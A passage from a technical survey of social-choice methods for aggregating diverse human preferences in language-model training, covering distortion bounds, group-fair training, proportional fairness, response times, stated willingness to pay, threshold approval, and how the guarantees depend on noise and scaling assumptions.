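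For the two-type population as a whole, R is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. At β = 4.6, the bound allows a loss of 0.67, which is more than the total welfare that could be lost. If each group contains only one type, R is zero in both groups, provided the KL limit allows the model to always give A or always give B. Distortion then approaches 1 in both groups.

Agreement only needs to be approximate. Suppose 95% of a group give A a value of 1 and everything else 0, and the other 5% do the same for B. R is then 0.05, so the loss is at most 0.067 and distortion is at most 1.08. But the 5% may still get nothing. The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, so a minority that the developer has not listed, or cannot recognise, is in the same position as the tenth user.

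### Two experiments

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the same ratings of four coffees as NLHF. They rescaled the 1-to-5 ratings to utilities between 0 and 1 and set aside another 375 participants to help choose the groups. The groups were everyone, women, people aged 45 or over, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

They split the data 100 times, each time training on nine tenths of the participants and measuring welfare on the remaining tenth. They recorded the distortion of the worst-off group for each split, then averaged the results.

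The second experiment used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of human raters. The model scored six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while taking on one of sixteen personas, which differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Four answers were correct but varied in style and technical detail, and two were wrong. The researchers combined the scores into 1,497 artificial respondents.

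The main runs used noiseless simulated comparisons, for which the theory gives no guarantee. The researchers also ran both experiments at β = 4, where D* is 2.07.

| Average worst-group distortion | Coffee, no noise | Coffee, β = 4 | Sky answers, no noise | Sky answers, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
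| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Uniform lottery, no training | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

For coffee, NLHF served its worst-off group less well than a uniform lottery, which involves no learning, because NLHF moved towards coffees that were popular overall but not among, for example, older participants. Loosening the KL limit let NLHF move further in that direction, and its worst-group distortion rose while GLHF's fell. GLHF's gains for the subgroups did not come at the expense of the average, since its overall distortion was 0.992, compared with 1.005 for NLHF.

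The uniform lottery did much worse on the sky answers, partly because it gave a wrong answer a third of the time.

GLHF chose its pairs actively in these runs, while NLHF used random pairs, but this explains little of the difference, most of which came from knowing the groups. When both methods learned from the same random pairs at β = 4, GLHF's worst-group distortion was still only about 1.10 in each experiment.

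How much it would help elsewhere is less clear. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment, after exploring the data, and deliberately included three whose preferences were contrary to the population's. NLHF does worst on groups like these, so the gap would probably be smaller for an arbitrary list of groups. The confidence intervals do not account for this selection.

The personas give GLHF an even more direct advantage. One group of personas prefers expressive writing, and some of the answers differ mainly in how expressive they are. Real account data would rarely match the differences between responses so closely. The personas' preferences also come from one model's predictions of what such people like, and the researchers built each persona by combining separately generated scores.

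The measured ratios depend on the assumption that the lowest rating is worth 0. If a group's best lottery is worth 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.5, distortion is 1.2, but if every rating were worth 0.5 more, distortion would be 1.1. Neither experiment compared GLHF with another method that uses group membership. With four coffees and five subgroups, developers could try training separately for each combination of subgroups that has enough people.

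### Fairness without a list of groups

Some developers cannot identify groups, or must give everyone the same lottery. They can still protect minorities by measuring something other than average utility. Ebadian and colleagues use proportional fairness, which looks at how much each user would gain, in relative terms, from a switch to another response:

PF(π) = the maximum, over responses y, of the average across users of u(y)/u(π)

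The lowest possible PF is 1. When utilities are known, the lottery with the highest Nash welfare (the product of everyone's utilities) achieves it. PF is infinite if any user gets zero utility from π but values some response.

In the ten-user example, nine users value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and the tenth values A at 0 and B at 0.8. Always choosing A has an infinite PF. The lottery with a PF of 1 picks A 40% of the time and B 60%, which gives the nine users an expected utility of 0.54 each and the tenth 0.48. Average utility is 0.534, only slightly below the 0.54 from always choosing A.

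A rule that uses only rankings can't find this lottery, but it can choose one that limits PF. A user gets at least u(y) whenever the lottery picks y or a response the user ranks above it. The user's ratio u(y)/u(π) is therefore at most 1 divided by the total probability of those responses, including y. Suppose nine users prefer A to B, one prefers B to A, and the lottery picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. For a switch to A, the average ratio is at most 0.9/0.75 + 0.1 = 1.3, and for a switch to B it is at most 0.9 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.3. PF is therefore at most 1.3 whatever the utilities are, and no other lottery has a lower limit for these rankings.

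Ebadian and colleagues prove that, for m alternatives, there is always a lottery with a PF of at most 2(1 + ln(2m)). Their proof uses a game like the one for stable lotteries, in which an opponent picks the alternative y to compare with the lottery.

1. It is again enough to find a good reply to known probabilities. The reply copies the opponent's probabilities half the time and picks uniformly the other half.
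2. Take any voter, and let T(j) be the probability that the reply picks one of the voter's top j alternatives. The opponent picks the voter's j-th alternative with probability at most 2(T(j) − T(j − 1)), and the voter's ratio is then at most 1/T(j).
3. The voter's expected ratio is therefore at most twice the sum of (T(j) − T(j − 1))/T(j), which is at most 2(1 + ln(1/T(1))). The uniform half of the reply makes T(1) at least 1/(2m), which gives the bound.

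With 100 alternatives, the bound on proportional fairness is 12.6, and no rule can guarantee less than (log₂ m)/2, or 3.3. With the 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens, the bound is still only 436, whereas the stable lottery rule's bound for average utility was about 10^47. The √m loss in average utility arises when one small bloc has nearly all the welfare at stake. Differences in how much users have at stake don't affect proportional fairness, because multiplying one user's utilities by a constant leaves that user's ratios unchanged. Users' utilities therefore don't need to be on a common scale.

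The same bound limits the loss in Nash welfare, taken as the geometric mean of utilities. Strategyproof rules do much worse, with a PF of at least order √m.

These results require each user's full, exact ranking. A variant of the coin-toss population shows that one comparison per user is not enough. Suppose half the users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Every comparison is then a 50-50 split at any noise level, so no rule can tell which response is a. With m responses, any rule gives at least one of them an expected probability of 1/m or less. If that response is a, the users who value only a would get at least m times as much if a were always chosen, so PF is at least m/2. Choosing uniformly at random guarantees a PF of at most m, so one comparison per user can improve that guarantee by at most a factor of 2. Full rankings would solve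 the problem here, because half the users would rank a first and half would rank it last, and choosing a half the time gives a PF of 1.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues find a similar limit in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), where the aim is to give each response a probability in proportion to the share of users who like it best. They prove that when M groups have different favourites, no method using only comparisons can guarantee each response more than 2/M of that probability. Suppose half the users rank M responses in some order and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair ties, so comparisons can't identify the two favourites. Any lottery gives some response a probability of at most 1/M, and that response could be the favourite of half the users, which would make its target probability 1/2.

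## What further information would remove the loss?

When each user answers one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D*(β), because the coin-toss population yields the same data whichever response is best. Developers can avoid this bound by recording something besides each user's choice, or by assuming more about how users differ.

### How long the choice took

People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to measure the strength of a preference. It assumes that people choose according to the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of choice in psychology. A user's leaning between responses x and y starts at zero and moves at random, but drifts towards the preferred response at a rate equal to the utility gap v. The user picks x if the leaning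 reaches a boundary b first, and y if it reaches −b first. More cautious users have higher boundaries.

If we ignore the time, the user picks x with probability σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b. The average decision time is b · tanh(bv)/v. At β = 4.6, in the model's own time units:

| Utility gap | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

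In the coin-toss population with ε = 0.1, users split evenly on every comparison, but their response times differ. Users who pick *a* take 4.1 units of time on average and users who reject it take 5.2, because the minority who care strongly about *a* nearly always pick it, and do so quickly.

An obvious way to use response times is to code each choice as +1 or −1 and divide the average choice by the average time. If everyone shares the same utilities, this ratio is proportional to the utility gap. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) builds on the ratio and shows that, in this case, timing saves a lot of data when preferences are strong and choices are nearly always the same. In a mixed population, the ratio can fail completely. In the coin-toss population, the average choice between a and another response is zero, so the ratio is zero, although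 the true average utility gap is 0.106.

Echenique and colleagues instead turn each timed choice into its own estimate of the gap. User i's estimate is z · w(t), where z is +1 for x and −1 for y, t is the time taken, and w is a weight that depends on b. They choose w so that the estimate is right on average for every possible v:

1. For a user with gap v, the choice and the time are independent, and z averages tanh(bv). The weight must therefore average v/tanh(bv) over that user's possible times.
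2. Compared with an indifferent user, a user with gap v takes time t with a probability density that is cosh(bv) · e^(−v²t/2) times as high. So if f is the indifferent user's density, the integral of w(t) · f(t) · e^(−v²t/2) must equal v/sinh(bv) for every v.
3. That integral is a Laplace transform, and a Laplace transform determines the function behind it. Exactly one smooth w meets the requirement, and it is a ratio of two series that a computer can evaluate easily.

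At b = 2.3, the weight is 1.86 for a choice made after 1 unit of time, 0.71 after 2 units and 0.002 after 10. A single estimate can lie far outside the possible range of −1 to 1. But the estimates are right on average for each user, so their mean over many users approaches the average utility gap for any mix of preferences, even with only one answer from each anonymous user. In the coin-toss population, if developers knew b, about 300 timed comparisons between a and another response would put the gap of 0.106 two standard errors above zero.

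The method extends to many responses if utilities are linear in a response's features. Developers regress the individual estimates on the feature differences between the two responses to get the population's average weights. Echenique and colleagues show that with unlimited data, the response that scores highest under these weights has the highest welfare, so distortion falls to 1.

### Finding the boundary

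Developers don't know b, but the fastest answers reveal it. The leaning needs time to cover the distance to the boundary, so very fast answers become rarer as b rises. Echenique and colleagues average e^(−λt) over all users, where a large λ makes everything except the fastest answers negligible. (This λ has nothing to do with the KL weight.) The average L(λ) is then close to C · e^(−b√(2λ)), where C depends on users' preferences. Taking a second average at 4λ removes C:

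b ≈ [ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)]/√(2λ)

The estimate converges to b if λ grows slowly with the number of users. In simulations with b = 1.25 and an average gap of 0.25, the error of an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit eventually stopped falling as data was added, while that of the timed estimate kept falling. Not knowing b made the timed estimate only moderately worse.

Relying on the fastest answers is a practical weakness, though. With 10,000 users and the value of λ from those simulations, the second average depends mostly on the one or two users expected to answer in under 0.1 units. An indifferent user takes 1.6 units on average. Among real annotators, many of the fastest answers are probably careless clicks, and at b = 2.3 a click after 0.1 units counts as a preference of 22.5. If 1% of users clicked at random that quickly, their clicks would cancel on average, but the estimate would need about seven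 times as much data, and the estimated b would be too low.

The test on real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants, who decided between a small reward today and a larger one up to a year later. The target was the average of the preference weights fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the timed estimate reached a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the target, while the choice-only estimate levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. These similarities correspond to angular errors of about 3.6° and 6.5°. Timing nearly halved the error, but the choice-only estimate was already good, and the options were quick to read because each was only a sum of money and a delay.

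### Reading time and caution

Most people need more than a minute to read two 200-word chatbot answers, and the decision itself may then take a few seconds. If everyone needs the same reading time, developers can estimate that time along with b by adding a third average, at 9λ, and then subtract it. If they ignore reading time, the estimate of b grows without limit as data accumulate. Reading times that vary from person to person are an open problem when each user answers only once.

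Response times also vary with the text, as Sawarni and colleagues note for language tasks. Echenique and colleagues suggest adding a feature to the drift to account for this. That can only partly solve the problem, because a long pair of answers takes longer to read whichever answer the user prefers, while changing the drift also affects which one the user picks.

The evidence on response times from language data is discouraging so far. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. The model learned to give larger reward gaps to comparisons that an annotator answered faster, with times ranked only within each annotator so that slow readers would not distort the result. The times did not help, but agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair did, raising accuracy on a separate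 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have made the times noisier. Their method also differs from the drift-diffusion estimate, so the result is stronger evidence about the quality of existing timing data than about the theory.

The other difficulty is that users may differ in how cautious they are. The estimate assumes that all users share one boundary, just as the distortion bounds assume one β. If boundaries differ, the estimated b approaches the lowest boundary in the population, and the method underestimates the preferences of careful users because they answer slowly. If a user's boundary is twice the lowest one, the method estimates that user's mild preferences at about 11% of their true size. Developers could estimate a separate boundary for each task or group of annotators, but this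 wouldn't correct for differences within a group.

Echenique and colleagues recommend that data collectors start recording response times, because doing so costs almost nothing and requires no information about who answered. It is much less certain whether the times would be clean enough to use.

### Asking how strong the preference is

Developers can also ask users directly how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that they need to, even when only one person's preferences matter. Their proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. The better model overall depends on which prompt matters more, but comparisons of answers to the same prompt are identical whichever one it is. A method that uses only such comparisons must therefore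 choose the same model in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong. In their illustration, one model avoids a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, while the other gives better answers to two of the three prompts, with each improvement worth 0.2.

This problem is separate from disagreement between users. It arises only if the model can't give the best answer to every prompt, so that training has to sacrifice some prompts for others. Real training seems to involve such trade-offs. In a DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples and found that the loss on 27 of them ended up higher than at the start, while the average loss fell. The theorem also assumes that people choose without error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for errors, one person's repeated choices would reveal the missing preference strengths, but preference data sets usually contain each pair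 only once.

To measure strength of preference, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) and an Anthropic data set. The labelers said naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than only picking an answer.

A cardinal version of DPO uses the stated amounts with only a small change to the method. Ordinary DPO fits the policy's implicit reward gaps to the picks, while the cardinal version fits them to the amounts by least squares. On held-out pairs, the cardinal version's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. Part of this improvement is expected, since only the cardinal version was trained on amounts, but it shows that the amounts are more than noise.

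| Test | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model the labeler preferred (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where it was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
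| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the most direct evidence, because the labelers judged whole models. (The percentages in the second row add up to more than 100 because labelers sometimes liked both models equally.) But the two models in each case differed on only three prompts, so the experiment is very different from ordinary training. The other rows come from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the new data. The cardinal version ranked hardly any more pairs correctly than DPO did. As hoped, it did better on pairs that labelers cared about and worse on matters of style. But these differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars. The differences also depend on the KL weight. With a weaker penalty, the cardinal version ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while with a stronger penalty both ranked only 34% correctly.

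In a third experiment, a reward model simulated the user and provided exact utility gaps. Cardinal DPO then achieved a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO, which shows how much preference strengths help when developers can measure them perfectly.

Asking people whether their preference is slight or clear takes less effort. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried these labels, but the 0.6 percentage point rise in accuracy was not statistically significant.

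### Is money a fair common scale?

Money has one clear advantage over a five-star rating, because an improvement worth $5 is meant to be worth exactly five improvements of $1. This is reasonable for one person if the amounts are small compared with the person's wealth. It is much less reasonable between people, because a rich user may offer $10 for something a poor user needs more but can only offer $1 for. Adding up the amounts would give rich users more influence.

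Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this problem by treating the developer's preferences as the ones that count, so they don't try to balance different people's interests. But they still pool amounts from five labelers, dividing each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put them on one scale. They justify this by proving that multiplying all of a decision-maker's rewards by the same constant doesn't change the result. The result can change, however, when the data come from several people and each person's rewards are multiplied by a different constant.

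Suppose user 1 would pay $10 for response A over B, while users 2 and 3 would each pay $1 for B over A. A is ahead by $8 in total. If user 1's amounts typically vary by $10 and the others' by $0.50, dividing by these figures turns the three amounts into 1, 2 and 2, and B is ahead by 3. This rescaling is right if user 1 is just richer and wrong if user 1 has more at stake, and we can't tell which from the amounts alone. The unit-sum scale has the same problem.

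The payments were hypothetical too. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which the amounts people say they would pay differ little from what they actually pay. Paid labelers have no particular reason to exaggerate, but users who knew that their answers would shape the model could gain influence by overstating the amounts.

### Knowing who answered

If developers know which answers come from the same person, or the same type of person, they can learn how strong preferences are without asking. The approximate correction to DPO by Shirali and colleagues needs only two answers per person. It uses how often the two answers agree to estimate how much utility gaps vary between users, and uses this variance to make a first correction for the curve σ. In a simulation with three user types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the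 highest average utility.

Shirali and colleagues get an exact result by supposing that developers can identify a few equally common types of user and ask one member of each type about every pair. The developers then keep only the unanimous answers. This works because a user's odds of picking x over y are e^(β · gap). The odds of unanimity for x rather than for y are the product of all the types' odds, so the logarithm of the odds of unanimity is β times the sum of the gaps.

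In the three-user example, where two users prefer A by 0.1 and one prefers B by 1, all three pick A 0.38% of the time and all three pick B 14.8% of the time when β = 4.6. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is −3.67. Dividing it by 3β gives −0.27, which is the average gap.

Ignoring disagreements wastes 85% of the answer sets in this example, and the share grows with more types. If ten types all preferred x by 0.1, they would agree less than 1% of the time. Yet Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO-style training can't do better when there are more than three types. If a loss function depends on a pair only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give its two responses, it must ignore every case of disagreement to reach the best policy with unlimited data. This is because such a loss fits only one number per pair, the average gap, while the frequency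 of a particular disagreement depends on each type's own gap.

They tested the unanimous-only loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chatbot data with three simulated types, who liked long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average utility rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a separate reward model. The simulation kept drawing answers for each pair until the three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the effort spent on the discarded answers.

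Developers can avoid the waste by giving up direct training. They can fit one reward model per type, average the rewards, and use the average to label a new set of comparisons for DPO. This uses all the answers and still finds the best policy, but it requires a model for each type and reliable knowledge of each person's type. These requirements are hard to meet if differences in taste don't follow any trait the developer can see.

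### A few questions about value

Another option is to ask whether each response reaches a given threshold of quality. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, study this in the classical setting, where voters report without error and each voter's utilities add up to 1. All voters face the same t thresholds and say, for each of the m alternatives, which thresholds its utility reaches. The paper covers elections of whole committees, but in the single-winner case, which is the relevant one here, a lottery can guarantee a distortion of at most 2m^(1/(t+1)), and a deterministic rule can guarantee at most 2(2m)^(1/t).

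In the lottery with 100 alternatives and one threshold, each person approves the alternatives they value at 0.1 or more. Half the time the lottery picks the alternative with the most approvals, and otherwise it picks one at random.

1. Count each approval as 0.1 and everything else as 0. This never overstates a utility. An approved alternative is worth at most 1, so it counts for at least a tenth of its value, and an alternative without approval loses less than 0.1.
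2. If the best alternative has welfare w, its count is therefore at least (w − 0.1)/10 per voter. The winner's count is at least as high, and so is its welfare.
3. A random alternative has an expected welfare of 0.01. Averaging the two halves gives at least w/20.

The distortion is at most 20, the same as the stable lottery rule guarantees from complete rankings. One yes-or-no question about each alternative is thus as good, by these bounds, as a full ranking of all 100. Further thresholds help quickly at first:

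| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery: distortion at most | 20 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Single choice: distortion at most | 400 | 28 | 12 | 4.3 |

About log₂ m thresholds reduce the distortion to a constant. Latifian and colleagues prove that no rule with the same number of thresholds can achieve a better growth rate, wherever the thresholds are placed.

For language models, these results apply at most to a shortlist of responses. There are 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens, so a constant guarantee over all of them would take more than 300 thresholds, and nobody could judge that many texts anyway. Even with a shortlist, the unit-sum scale would require a user to decide whether a response accounts for a tenth of the total value of all the responses on the list, and the right answer would change whenever someone added a paraphrase. The lottery's proof works equally well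 if each user's favourite is worth 1, and the user then only has to decide whether a response is at least a tenth as good as their favourite, which is easier. This scale still gives every user the same maximum influence. A user who hesitates near the threshold may also answer inconsistently, which the theory doesn't allow for.

### Assuming more instead of asking more

*The Sign Estimator* needs no new data. It assumes that, for any two responses, users' utility gaps are spread symmetrically around the average gap. Economists often make the stronger assumption that preference weights follow a normal distribution. The condition also holds for two groups of equal size, however much they disagree.

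Under this assumption, the response with higher welfare always wins a majority of comparisons. If the average gap between x and y is zero, then for every user who prefers x by some amount, another prefers y by the same amount. Since σ is symmetric too, x wins exactly half its comparisons with y. Raising the average gap raises the win rate, so x wins more than half exactly when its welfare is higher. The response with the highest welfare therefore beats every other by majority, so Copeland's rule and NLHF would also find it with unlimited data and no KL limit.

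RLHF may still fail. Suppose half the users give two features weights of 2 and −1, and the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so the second feature should not matter. But the first half have stronger preferences and choose more predictably, which reduces their influence on the fitted reward. If feature differences are Gaussian, the fitted reward gives the second feature about a fifth as much weight as the first.

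The sign estimator changes only the loss function. It selects the reward that matches as many recorded choices as possible, regardless of the size of the reward gap. Finding the exact optimum can be computationally intractable, so developers would replace the count with a smooth approximation. If utilities are linear in the features, the method recovers the direction of the average weights but not their scale, which developers can compensate for by adjusting the KL weight. With n comparisons, the error in the direction shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most statistical estimates.

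An experiment compared the two methods on 200 "digital twins", language-model personas built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the probability that each twin would prefer one chatbot answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the angle between the fitted and true average weights was 63° with the usual loss and 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average was about 12% with the usual loss and 8% with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used information about which comparisons came from the same twin and sorted the twins into groups.

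The twins did not satisfy the symmetry condition exactly, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. They also disagreed little, with choice probabilities typically differing by 10 percentage points. When the differences between twins were made about 3.5 times as large, the shares of wrongly ranked pairs were 18% and 11%.

Making those differences larger doesn't produce the worst case, because it doesn't make them more lopsided. The coin-toss population is far from symmetric, since 19% of users prefer a by a full point and 81% prefer the alternative by 0.1. The three-user vote and the Pell Grant example are lopsided in the same way. The sign estimator follows the majority here, so it doesn't prevent the loss when a small group has much more at stake than everyone else.

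## How much do the bounds depend on their assumptions?

The D*(β) guarantees assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone shares one β, and that errors follow the logistic curve. They also treat each prompt separately and cover the least favourable population. Comparisons alone can't confirm most of these assumptions, and some affect the bounds far more than others.

### Where is zero?

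If the best response has a welfare of 0.2 and a method picks one with 0.1, the ratio is 2. Adding 0.5 to every utility raises these to 0.7 and 0.6, and the ratio drops to 1.17. Users still make the same choices, because the gaps between utilities haven't changed.

Gölz and colleagues defend limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 as a weaker assumption than any of the normalisations in classical work, such as unit-sum utilities. That is a fair reply to the complaint that they assume too much about users, but it doesn't settle whether the response worth 0 is a useless answer or a dangerous one. If it is a dangerous one, ordinary answers might all lie between 0.8 and 1, and choosing badly among them could lose at most a factor of 1.25. If users err 1% of the time when ordinary answers differ by the full 0.2, β is 4.6/0.2 = 23 and D* is 11.5. That bound is true, but it is useless because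 it is so far above 1.25. If the worst ordinary answer is worth 0 instead, the same choices give a D* of 2.34.

If a developer counts only the improvement over the untrained model, no finite guarantee is possible. Suppose the untrained model chooses uniformly among 100 alternatives in the coin-toss population with ε = 0.1. Its welfare is 0.082, and the best alternative has a welfare of 0.187. No rule is guaranteed to find that alternative, so in the worst case training adds none of the available 0.105. The guarantee on total welfare then covers only what users already had before training.

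### Measuring the difference instead

Regret avoids the problem because it is a difference instead of a ratio. Caragiannis and colleagues define it as the largest possible difference between the best welfare and the welfare of a rule's choice. Adding a constant to a user's utilities doesn't change regret, even if the constant differs between users.

The argument for maximal lotteries under noisy choice also gives a bound on regret:

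1. The lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best response. If a user's gap is the utility of the lottery's draw minus that of the best response, the average of σ(β · gap) − 1/2 is therefore at least 0.
2. Because σ is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, the average gap is lowest when some users lose a full point and all the others gain the same modest amount, ε.
3. At β = 4.6 the worst ε is about 0.365. Then 41% of users lose 1 and 59% gain 0.365, an average loss of 0.197.

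The coin-toss population with ε = 0.365 shows that no rule can guarantee less when there are many alternatives and each user answers once. Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | Smallest ratio any rule can guarantee (D*) | Smallest regret any rule can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.07 |
| ln 99 ≈ 4.6 | 2.34 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.40 |

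As β grows, the ratio can increase without bound, but regret, the difference in welfare, never exceeds 1/2. The two measures also rank failures differently. When RLHF lost a factor of 551 at β = 10, regret was 0.10. In the example at β = 4.6, the factor was smaller, 5.2, but regret was larger, 0.17.

Measuring regret instead of distortion also removes the classical bounds' dependence on the number of alternatives. With unit-sum utilities and a single winner, plurality's regret is at most 1/2. Caragiannis and colleagues show that no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 1/2, and no randomized rule can guarantee less than 1/4. In their simulations with eight voters and ten alternatives, average regret was generally below 0.1.

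*Worst-Case Voting When the Stakes Are High* (Kahng and Kehne, 2022) argues that the difference between the best alternative's welfare and the chosen one's is a better measure than their ratio when some alternative may offer a great deal of welfare. A rule designed for the ratio has to guard against populations where even the best alternative offers almost no welfare, so it may do worse for populations where much more is at stake.

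But a bound on regret can guarantee nothing in those low-welfare cases. If only 5% of users need a certain piece of information and nobody else values anything in the answer, the best welfare is at most 0.05. A regret bound of 0.197 then allows a method to lose all of it, while D* still guarantees 43% of it. Regret also depends on the unit of utility, since doubling everyone's utilities doubles the regret but leaves the distortion ratio unchanged.

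### How much can one person count?

The upper limit of 1 restricts how much any one person can have at stake. Suppose users 1 and 2 each prefer A by 0.4 and user 3 prefers B by 0.5, so A is ahead by 0.3 in total. If user 3's stakes are really ten times larger, B is ahead by 4.2, but the comparisons are the same as long as user 3 chooses as reliably as before.

If users' stakes can differ by a factor of ten without affecting their choices, the best possible distortion bound becomes ten times larger, or 23.4 at β = 4.6. Multiplying each user's utilities by a factor between 1 and 10 raises the best achievable welfare at most tenfold and never lowers the welfare of the method's choice, so distortion can grow at most tenfold. It can grow by the full factor of ten in the coin-toss population, if the minority's stakes are ten times larger than the model assumes.

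*Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives an example from housing policy. One in ten residents is a renter at risk of losing their home, and each renter values a building proposal at 100. The rest are homeowners, who each value its rejection at 1. A majority rejects the proposal, although accepting it would give about 11 times as much welfare.

The noise model would prevent this. On a scale where the renters' stake is 1, the homeowners' is 0.01, so at β = 4.6 homeowners vote to reject the proposal only 51% of the time, and it passes with 54% of the vote. This is hard to believe of homeowners, because nothing about a renter's situation makes a homeowner's vote less reliable. If both groups instead erred 1% of the time, 89% of all votes would be to reject.

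Flanigan and colleagues propose weighting votes by stakes. If a voter's stakes are measured by the utility of their favourite, or by the gap in utility between their favourite and least favourite, this reduces plurality's distortion for exact rankings from unlimited to m. If the stakes are estimated to within a factor of δ, the bound is multiplied by δ, so even a rough estimate of who is most affected helps. A developer could, for example, give more weight to patients' comparisons on medical prompts, but would have to justify the weights.

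One can also defend the limit of 1 on the moral ground that no user should count for more than a fixed amount, however strongly they feel. The bounds then apply to a measure of welfare in which user 3's preference counts for at most 1.

### Is everyone equally reliable?

Choice probabilities depend on β multiplied by the utility gap, so a user with β = 4.6 and a gap of 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with β = 9.2 and a gap of 0.5. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on personalising models, requires each user's preference weights to sum to 1, which makes β identifiable, but only relative to that scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person a separate β, so it estimates only the product of β and the person's preference parameters.

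If reliability varies between a lowest value β₁ and a highest value β₂, with all utilities still between 0 and 1, the linearisation lemma gives a best possible guarantee of

(β₂/4)/(σ(β₁) − 1/2)

The worst case is a careless minority with strong preferences and a careful majority with weak ones. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a data set of clinicians' judgments on mental healthcare, fits a separate slope for each annotator and restricts it to between 0.5 and 2. The researchers chose these limits to keep the fit stable, so the limits are not estimates of how much clinicians vary. But if users' reliability did range from half to double 4.6, the factor would be 5.6 instead of 2.34.

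### Does the noise have the right shape?

The logistic curve comes from Gumbel noise, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also notes, and other kinds of error produce other curves. For any symmetric curve that is steepest at zero and flattens towards both ends, the smallest factor that a rule can guarantee is the slope at zero divided by the slope of the chord to the largest gap. The following curves all have a 1% error rate at a gap of 1:

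| Source of errors | Smallest factor any rule can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Normal noise | 1.89 |
| Logistic noise | 2.34 |
| Random answers 2% of the time, otherwise logistic noise with β = 20 | 10.0 |

The last row is the worrying one because, if most errors on easy comparisons are careless clicks, a 1% error rate is little evidence of how people choose when their preferences are weak.

Whitfill and Slocum raise the more basic objection that how reliably people choose between two answers may depend on how easy the difference is to see, and not just on how much they care about it. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are the same, although the difference in medical advice matters far more.

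Suppose 60% of users prefer x by 0.01 because it is tidier, and 40% prefer y by 1 because it contains a warning they need. If both groups choose the response they prefer 99% of the time, x wins about 60% of comparisons, although y adds 67 times as much welfare. This is the noiseless majority vote again, and D* no longer limits the loss. This seems the most damaging objection to the noise model, because the improvement over the classical theory depends on people choosing inconsistently when their preferences are weak.

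Whitfill and Slocum also found that the amounts their labelers would pay for the better answer had a more sharply peaked distribution than the logistic, with tails that fell off faster. They take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but it is fairly indirect. The amounts come from thousands of different pairs, so their distribution mixes real differences in quality with noise. A direct test would need one person's repeated judgments of the same pair, which are what the logistic assumption describes.

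### What do agreement rates reveal about β?

Gölz and colleagues derive their value of 4.6 from an assumed error rate of 1% at the largest gap, not from data. The result is not very sensitive to this rate. A rate of 10% gives a D* of 1.37, and 0.1% gives 3.46. For small error rates, each tenfold reduction adds about 1.15 to D*.

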